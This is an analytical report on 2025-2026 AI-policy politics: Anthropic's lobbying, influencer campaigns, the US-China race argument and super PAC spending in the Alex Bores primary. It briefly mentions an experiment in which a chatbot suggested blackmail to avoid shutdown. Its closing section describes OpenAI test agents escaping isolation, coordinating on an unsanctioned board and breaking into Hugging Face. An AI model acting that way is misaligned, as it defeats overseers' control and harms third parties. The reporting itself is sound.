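In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature" that people had to acknowledge before they could tame it (404 Media). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

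Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks was hardly a neutral judge, since he came from venture capital, which makes its money from start-ups.

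The rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover Anthropic itself but exempt ordinary start-ups. They would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a measure of computing effort, and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). If Sacks is right, we would expect Anthropic to ask for rules that weigh most heavily on small companies.

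A narrower version of the charge is still defensible. If testing, audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.1%. The rules would protect the leaders from the few companies about to catch up with them, which is roughly the complaint in Tech Trenches.

Anthropic's lobbying has also differed from its essays, but in the opposite direction from the one Sacks described. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been showing congressional staff. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state AI safety rules. After criticism,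 an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should be a floor and that states should be free to go further. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), he added that obeying the federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits.

Judging by the draft, Anthropic seems to have wanted lighter and more uniform rules than it asked for in public. That is a familiar kind of self-interest, but it fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic frightens people to get as much regulation as possible.

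Some of the companies' private planning also fits more than one explanation. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an October Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for public revolt after an AI catastrophe and hoped to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI replied that its exercises covered many scenarios and treated none as inevitable. Critics of regulatory capture would expect companies to want to influence the laws. But the executives were apparently also worried in private, which is hard to explain as a sales pitch.

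### What the companies have given up

The best available test of a company's sincerity is whether it keeps warning about AI when doing so hurts its business, because a company that only wants publicity would probably stop. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission.

| Anthropic's decision | What it gave up | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
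| Delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for tests on biological weapons, February 2025 | About a week, while raising money | Partly, through press reports |
| Refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, by February 2026 | Federal business | Yes |
| Held back Mythos, February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Partly, because only Anthropic knows when the model was ready |
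| Postponed training its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | No |

Anthropic's safety staff feared that the model could help make biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the decision to wait "painful", but within about a week tests showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared (Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025)).

The dispute with the military was far more expensive. Anthropic would not let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. A federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but an appeals panel upheld the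 label in September. The dispute shows that Anthropic will lose money over a stated principle, and a company whose main plan was to win over regulators would probably have avoided a public fight with the government. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's leaders believe their gravest warnings, because it was about surveillance and weapons rather than extinction.

OpenAI has also made some sacrifices. In late September 2026 it held back a new model after the model performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times.

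The training delay is the hardest to judge, because only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches also found that Anthropic's prospectus had listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk before Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors do not seem to have minded. But the rise doesn't prove that the warning helped the share price, because funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day.

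Anthropic has meanwhile kept racing its competitors, and plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated after visiting the company that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Amodei signed in 2023, organised a coalition that declared Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Amodei responds that a six-week delay is substantial when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart, and he has promised to extend it if the safety work is not good enough by January. A delay long enough to let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be much stronger evidence, provided that the outside evaluators Amodei wants in every leading company could confirm it.

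## The industry campaign about China and American AI

Opponents of strict AI rules often accuse safety advocates of fearmongering, as David Sacks did with Anthropic. Some of these opponents also appeal to fear, warning that China will overtake the United States if regulation slows American companies down.

### Build American AI

Build American AI, a group that spreads this warning, started in October 2025 as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded largely by AI investors and executives. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the super PAC would spend on the 2026 elections, while the new group would run issue ads for the industry's legislative agenda, above all for federal rules to replace state ones. The heads of Leading the Future said they would "expose and challenge the misinformation" of groups that, in their view, undermine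 America's ability to lead.

Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that can campaign on issues without publishing who funds it, unlike a super PAC, which must name its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026, and in August it had about $50 million, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Filings show that it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out that nobody outside the group knows whether AI companies or executives also gave to it directly.

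In February 2026 the group announced that it had 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found from Google's and Meta's advertising data that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000, a little over a dollar a name, on ads that asked people to give their contact details to help American AI "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Brad Carson, who co-leads a rival group, Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

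Most of the names seem to belong to real people, but entering an email address takes little commitment, and some people may have misunderstood what they were joining. One ad said "Congress must act now", which a supporter of strict rules could also endorse. Outside the privacy policy, Transformer found only one mention of regulation on the group's website, in a template letter asking legislators to remove unnecessary rules.

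### The influencer campaign

In May 2026 Wired reported that Build American AI was also paying social media influencers. In the first of the campaign's two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, lifestyle creators posted about family routines or productivity and praised American AI. One creator with 1.4 million Instagram followers wrote on 1 April that the country had to invest in American technology to keep its lead and create jobs. She labelled the post as an advertisement but didn't name the advertiser. When the Russian news site The Insider checked after Wired's story, the post had a new line about being proud to work with Build American AI.

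In the second phase, marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting China's technological progress as a threat. In a sample script, the speaker says she has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI. She worries that China could get her and her children's personal data and take jobs that belong in America, and she says she is on America's team. The agencies suggested working such lines into videos about cooking or childcare. Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to make their lifestyle videos political.

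This is a fear appeal about jobs and children, the subjects that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend to safety campaigners. It presents a rivalry between governments as a danger to the viewer's own family. The reasoning is weak, since a Chinese company can collect a family's data through a popular app whether or not China leads in AI. Nobody has published a test of whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

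*The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, adds that the agencies wanted women with left-leaning audiences. Those viewers would be less likely to listen to a Republican senator making the same case.

A Republican operative answered Wired's enquiry on the group's behalf, according to the newsletter. OpenAI told Wired that it had no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and had not given either of them money or other support. Palantir, a defence and data company, also denied funding them. OpenAI's denial covers the company but not its president, Greg Brockman, who gave to Leading the Future personally.

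An advertising label without a sponsor's name may well be legal. No federal rule makes influencers disclose payments for political support on social media, and only a few states have one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But viewers need to know who is paying to judge the message, and in the first phase some could not find out.

### Safety groups pay creators too

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science series SciShow drew 1.8 million. One of the collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The viewing figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn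 on humanity* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, enough for 20 TikTok videos at the price the agencies offered. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced creators, required participants to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Work on workplace automation counted, as did work on catastrophe.

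Like Build American AI, safety groups also pay creators whose audiences trust them for other reasons. The newspaper names the sponsors but doesn't describe the labels viewers saw, so we can't tell from its report whether the safety groups were more open. They do seem to have given creators more freedom than Build American AI, whose script about Team USA left less room for disagreement. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

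The safety side also has hidden donors. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety and transparency, has the same legal form as Build American AI. It had more than $50 million in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and Anthropic was its only disclosed donor when Transformer wrote about the group.

Safety creators also look for the most alarming angle. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. One video is weak evidence, and fear words slightly reduced clicks in the Upworthy tests.

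### The race argument

Behind the influencers' scripts is an argument that politicians and companies make more carefully:

1. The country that leads in AI will have a decisive advantage in national security.
2. Safety rules slow the leader down.
3. Safety rules therefore endanger national security.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Companies that favour more regulation also make parts of this argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

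The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone, because a rule that slows development somewhat could prevent a worse danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the conclusion also requires that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. Abiri teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale Law School. Readers worried about Chinese influence may distrust him because of his Peking University post, but most of his evidence is public and Western.

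The best case for the argument starts with how hard it is to catch up in AI. The most advanced models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, the United States restricts exports of the best chips, and businesses that rely on American software find it expensive to switch. A leader could use AI to improve its intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning, and each gain could make the next one easier. Complying with AI rules takes money and staff away from research, and a start-up may have little of either. Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that a pause on state AI rules would help American companies compete with China without leaving people unprotected, because consumer-protection, civil-rights and product-liability law already covered many harms.

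China is also a real competitor in AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Congress that China was "running several different AI races" at once (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). But he proposed responding with export controls, help with building data centres and support for open-source models, all of which the government could do while still requiring safety tests.

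#### Does a lead last?

Abiri's main evidence comes from a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over roughly that period, the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI and nearly 12 times its private investment. Abiri attributes the narrowing gap to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take their know-how to new employers.

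These figures are old by the standards of AI, and Capelouto reported in May 2026 that Chinese models still lagged. A narrow lead can also support the opposite conclusion, because if America is only a few months ahead, a delay of a few months is enough to lose first place.

#### How much do rules slow developers?

Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up an industry. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system, which he credits to fixed deadlines, clear requirements and enough resources. This shows that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that companies would be slower with no review at all. He also concedes that bad rules do harm, and cites an estimate that American banking reforms after the financial crisis added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

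His reply to the claim that China races without restraint is stronger. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release, and one of these rules delayed a chatbot from the technology company Baidu by about six months. But that delay also supports the second premise of the race argument. China also dropped a plan to license every such service in advance, apparently to help its own companies.

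How much safety rules reduce the American lead over China depends on whether they delay releases or slow research. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If a safety test delays every release by one month but research continues in the meantime, the lead in released products falls to seven months and stays there. If rules instead slow all American research by 10%, American companies make 10.8 months of progress in a year while China makes 12, so the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and disappears in a little under seven years. Campaigners who say that rules "slow America down" rarely specify which kind of delay they mean.

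#### Does being first make a country safer?

Abiri thinks that a country that races to develop AI without rules endangers itself. The race exposes people to misinformation and cyberattacks in the short term, later helps small groups make biological weapons, and may eventually produce systems that nobody can control. Rivals soon acquire the same capabilities, so the country loses its advantage but still faces these dangers.

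He accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, and the two sides mainly disagree about whether it would. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research, as it does in *AI 2027*, has reason to think that even a few months' lead could be decisive. But that person also has more reason to fear losing control of the winning system, in which case beating China would do little good.

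### Is China behind the opposition?

In 2026 the industry's supporters also countered that China was stirring up opposition to American data centres. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money". House Speaker Mike Johnson later called the opposition a "Chinese psyop", according to Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”*.

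Some Chinese interference did take place. On 10 June OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The people behind the first probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Suspected fake accounts then posted this material on X beside links to genuine news stories. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and was connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

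Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no visible engagement, and the company found no sign that they had spread beyond X. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, said that "the debate existed already". OpenAI's finding of little effect is more believable because the company needs data centres and was itself a target, which gave it a strong incentive to make the threat look large.

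X reported in August that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted manipulatively about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Elon Musk owns X, and his AI business depends on data centres.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes cryptocurrency, made a much broader accusation in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It blamed Chinese and Russian state media, American non-profits funded by the Shanghai-based businessman Neville Roy Singham, and foreign billionaires, chiefly Swiss and British. It also attacked Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese scholars to an April Senate discussion of AI's existential threat, extending a charge about data centres to people who warn of extinction. The institute concluded that the choice was "between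 American AI or Chinese AI", which leaves out American AI with safety rules.

The institute documents real articles and grants, but its evidence of what they caused is much weaker. For example, it treats the 107 days between a campaigners' letter and a Senate bill as a sign of coordination, although campaigners of every kind write to legislators hoping for a bill. Sam Lyman, who wrote the institute's account, used to work for Riot Platforms, which runs large data centres and sponsored the institute's 2026 summit. Popular Information notes that Lyman himself calls much of the opposition "indisputably authentic".

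Researchers without a stake in data centres found little to support the charge. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said in WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, "We haven't found much." The same NPR report checked a claim by the investor Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a huge data centre in Utah, that a local non-profit was working for China. The non-profit's communications director said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were involved, but its tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in earlier years.

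The change in opinion also counts against the theory, because it is too large to be explained by posts that hardly anyone saw. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites two Heatmap polls on whether voters would accept a data centre near their homes. Voters were evenly split in August 2025, and 71% were opposed by May 2026.

A dispute in Landover, Maryland, fits the theory better. A resident's petition against a $5 billion data centre had 180 signatures before the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a Marxist group with reported links to Singham's network, promoted it in a video. It later passed 20,000, according to RedState's *China-Linked Marxist Group Helps Put $5 Billion Maryland Data Center on Ice* (2026), a hostile account. The resident said the video had helped and she had taken no money from groups connected to China. The party probably brought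 the petition attention, but the complaint was hers, and the people who signed had their own reasons for doing so.

The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* asks state officials to separate domestic debate from stories that Beijing starts or fuels. This is sensible but hard to do when the fake accounts repeat a true story about electricity prices. It is also politically risky. Domino Theory reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that telling millions of Americans the Communist Party had paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message".

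Chinese state media used the American campaign to argue that Americans were exaggerating the threat from China. On the day OpenAI described the banned accounts, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cited Wired's story about Build American AI as evidence.

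## The super PAC contest over Alex Bores

Build American AI argues about policy, while its parent, the super PAC Leading the Future, spends its money on elections. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly who wanted stricter AI rules. A rival network of super PACs supported him, and his Democratic primary, held in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026, became by far the most expensive fight between the two networks. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the primary in effect decided who would go to Congress.

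### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores trained as a computer scientist and worked for Palantir until 2019. He says he quit because the company was helping the first Trump administration enforce immigration law. In the Assembly he was the lead sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after weakening it. The law makes large AI developers report dangerous incidents to the state and file reports on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks. Newsday (2026) describes these as risks that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI system engineering a new virus.

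As a candidate, Bores proposed going beyond disclosure, with independent safety tests for the most advanced models and emergency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and stakes in leading AI companies to compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

Leading the Future had opposed the original RAISE bill and accepted the weaker one, but it still called Bores's views extreme. It copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, describes the strategy as collecting a very large fund, punishing candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and rewarding friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of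 Ohio, who lost. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

Brown was a Democrat in a strongly Republican state, so he might have lost even if Fairshake had not spent money against him. But the strategy works as long as other politicians believe that the spending beat him.

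Leading the Future could hope to do little more in Manhattan than send a signal, because Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Defeating Bores would not give the district a representative who opposed AI rules. Brad Carson, who co-leads the network that supported Bores, told Newsday, "We win either way," and called Lasher "very good on AI issues too."

### The two networks

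The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity have also given money. Leading the Future passes most of its funds to two other super PACs: Think Big, which appeals to Democratic voters, and American Mission, which appeals to Republicans. Leading the Future's main aim is a single federal standard that would override stronger state laws, according to Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political spending. The network says it favours regulation, provided Congress writes it.

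Public First Action, a non-profit, leads the other network and finances three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First. According to the Texas Tribune, Public First Action's aims include preserving states' power to regulate AI, legally protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing with advanced models.

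In April 2026 Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million but had disclosed only about $50 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, reports that by November federal filings showed the network had received the full $125 million. The public knows less about where the money went. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission had hidden their spending by paying suppliers through shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

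Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, with $20 million in February and $20 million in July, a month after the primary. Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use either gift to influence an election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April that many news outlets, including Transformer itself, had assumed the money would pay for campaign ads. Anthropic revealed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the first gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

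The restriction probably limits the network less than it seems to. Non-profits of this type usually have to keep election work below half of their spending, so a group with $20 million from other donors could spend just under $10 million on elections. If Anthropic then gave it $20 million for public education, that limit would double, and the group could spend almost all of the other donors' money on elections.

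Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. The super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, and passed nearly all the money to Jobs and Democracy, the main spender on Bores's side (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*).

### Counting the money

Published totals for the race and for the whole season differ, mostly because they cover different groups and periods.

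| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge, for The Intercept | $21.3 million | The two networks' spending for and against Bores |
| Rogelberg, for Fortune | $27 million | Spending for and against Bores by all AI-related super PACs |
| Sledge, for The Intercept | $50.7 million | The two networks' spending in all the 2026 primaries |
| Rogelberg, for Fortune | More than $50 million | All AI-related super PACs' spending on 2026 elections up to late June |
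| Koltai, for Bellingcat | About $52 million | Everything Leading the Future had paid out by the autumn, including $40 million to its own affiliates |

The two totals for the Bores race differ because the lower one, The Intercept's $21.3 million, leaves out two groups. It matches Transformer's report that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores and Jobs and Democracy spent more than $13 million for him. Two groups outside those networks also supported Bores. You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement, spent $2.5 million. Including both groups brings the total to about $27 million.

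The three national totals are similar only by coincidence. Fortune's runs only to late June and includes groups outside the two networks. The Intercept's excludes those groups but covers the later primaries. Bellingcat's is mostly transfers within one network, so adding it to what Think Big and American Mission spent on ads would count the same dollars twice.

The industry groups had raised more, but by late June the safety groups had spent more, nearly $28 million against $22 million by Transformer's count. The difference was due to the Bores race, a single Manhattan primary that accounted for about two-thirds of the safety groups' election spending. On other races, the safety groups had spent about $9 million and the industry groups about $14 million. At the end of June, Leading the Future still had $31.5 million, while the three Public First super PACs had about $2.1 million between them,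 although the non-profit behind them could send more.

### What the ads said

Three of the five commercials shown during a break in the candidates' televised debate in early June were about Bores, according to Associated Press' *Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district* (2026). Think Big's ad claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him. In one, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC funded by Trump's biggest donors to destroy Bores, and the other called him a champion of the working class.

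Leading the Future also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir and for taking donations from its employees, although one of the super PAC's own donors co-founded Palantir. In these attacks, the super PAC did not argue that AI regulation was a bad idea. It was trying to reach Manhattan Democrats, who were more likely to turn against a candidate over immigration enforcement than over rules on reporting AI incidents.

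In other races, the networks often left AI out of their ads. Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against congressional candidates. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both ads. In Texas, the Public First network also ran ads for a Republican and a Democrat that took opposite positions on Trump. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

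The Texas Tribune found the same pattern in that state's primaries. The ad for Gober came closest to the subject when it promised investment in technology to "defeat China". An ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Republican, said she would promote "American innovation". American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober, so many voters in his district probably learned about him mainly from an AI industry group without knowing it.

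Groups trying to change AI policy have several reasons not to mention AI in their ads. One reason for industry groups is that AI is unpopular. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits, so an ad that linked a candidate to AI companies could lose the candidate votes.

Most voters agree with the safety network, so unpopularity cannot explain why the network also avoids the subject, but AI's low importance to voters can. Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance to voters faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39, according to Rogelberg. An ad of about 30 seconds will usually win more votes by talking about Trump or the cost of living than by talking about AI.

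Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that candidates notice who spends on their behalf. A super PAC can therefore win a politician's goodwill with an ad about something other than AI, even if voters don't know who paid for it. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the groups mostly look for candidates who already agree with them, in which case they don't have to persuade anyone about AI.

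Such ads may help elect members of Congress who will vote on AI rules, but they do not change what people think about AI or how much they care about it. If a candidate advertised as a "MAGA warrior" wins, that is not evidence that his voters want light regulation.

### Why Bores lost

Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, a margin of about 4,300 votes out of 108,000. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, finished a distant third.

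Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but Lasher had been the favourite before the super PAC spent anything. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Geography probably helped too. Lasher represents the West Side in the Assembly and Bores the East Side, but Lasher also did well in parts of the East Side where observers had expected Bores to win.

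Some safety advocates argue that the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10% in November, when Leading the Future entered the race, and at 31% the day before the vote.

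But Lasher also rose, without super PAC attacks that could explain it. In two February polls by Schoen Cooperman Research, Bores had 9% and 11%, while Lasher had 8% and 6%. About a third of voters were undecided, and both men gained as people made up their minds. Lasher's odds on Kalshi also rose, from 61% to 68%. Calvin's argument holds only if Bores gained more than he would have without the attacks, and neither the polls nor the odds can establish that.

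The money spent for Bores may have hurt him too. Lasher told the debate audience that Bores was telling "half the story" by complaining about one AI company's millions while Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire supported him. Schlossberg said Bores was caught in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Both companies said they had not paid for election ads, but the distinction between a company and its president or employees is hard to explain in a debate. Bores's best argument was that AI interests were trying to buy the seat, and more than $19 million in support from groups with ties to AI made that argument harder to use.

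Voters who wanted AI regulation had little reason to choose between the leading candidates on that issue. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres and limits on the government's use of AI for surveillance. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Manhattan Democrats wanted oversight.

### Separating the ads from everything else

At the $200 per vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for television advertising, the $19 million spent for Bores would have gained him 95,000 votes in an election where only 108,000 people voted. He received fewer than 38,000, so his supporters spent about $500 for every vote he got, including those he would have won anyway. The estimate fails at this level of spending. Another ad probably adds very little once viewers have seen three about the same man in one break.

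The final result is also consistent with many different effects of the ads. If Bores would have won 33% without any AI money, and the attacks lowered his share by 3 points while the supportive ads raised it by 5, he would end up with 35%. He would also end up with 35% if he started at 38%, the attacks took away 5 points and the support added 2. The attacks would have decided the election only in the second case.

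Comparing spending with the polls over time does not show whether the money affected the race, because each side reacted to the other and to the race itself. Larsen said his decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats", and much of the money for Bores arrived near the end, when polls showed him close to Lasher. Independent polling in April put Bores nine points behind, while every poll in May showed the two within four points of each other. The donations may have helped him catch up, or donors may have given because he was already catching up.

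Adding more races helps only if the super PACs did not choose them for being easy to win. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won all three of the Republican primaries it had entered on the first night of the season in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). But AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, as Kovacevich pointed out, and incumbents usually win, so a network could build an impressive record by backing favourites without changing any result.

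The two networks could have measured the effect of their mailings and online ads by leaving out a random selection of households, then surveying both groups. This would not have measured the effect of the television commercials or the news coverage.

### Whether the attacks backfired

The attacks almost certainly made Bores better known outside New York. They turned a local primary into a national news story, and much of the coverage was favourable to him. According to the Associated Press, the spending seemed to raise his profile more than it damaged him, because it let him present himself as the candidate who would regulate a technology that worries many Americans.

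The evidence is weaker for voters in the district, because betting odds and news coverage do not measure how many of them knew Bores's name, and he would have become better known in any competitive race. The evidence is weaker still for the RAISE Act. News reports about the race explained the law, but ads about Palantir and corporate donors gave viewers no reason to look it up. Some voters may have learned that Bores had annoyed the AI industry without learning how.

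Leading the Future's attempt to make an example of Bores had a clearer effect on donors, prompting some to fund its opponents. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). The group has an interest in saying so, but Larsen gave the same reason for his own spending.

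Leading the Future was mainly trying to send a message to other politicians, and that message was muddled. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". Leading the Future did not celebrate, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto issued a general statement about national rules with "strong and smart guardrails". On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, won his state Senate primary after campaigning against AI super PAC money. Both networks then stayed out of most contested races in the general election.

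Still, the $8 million could have deterred some state legislators from sponsoring AI bills without anyone knowing, since they would not have announced their decision. Bores could raise millions because he was the first target and a national story. Later candidates might face the same attack ads without the publicity that helped him raise money.

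## The Hugging Face break-in and its effect on risk messages

Less than three weeks after Alex Bores lost his primary, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Critics had called safety advocates' forecasts untestable, but the advocates could now cite a real case. By mid-August a research firm had put the break-in into a campaign script in place of warnings from chief executives.

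### What the agents did

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026 OpenAI was using 898 practice tasks to measure how well its models could hack. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 (93%) of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

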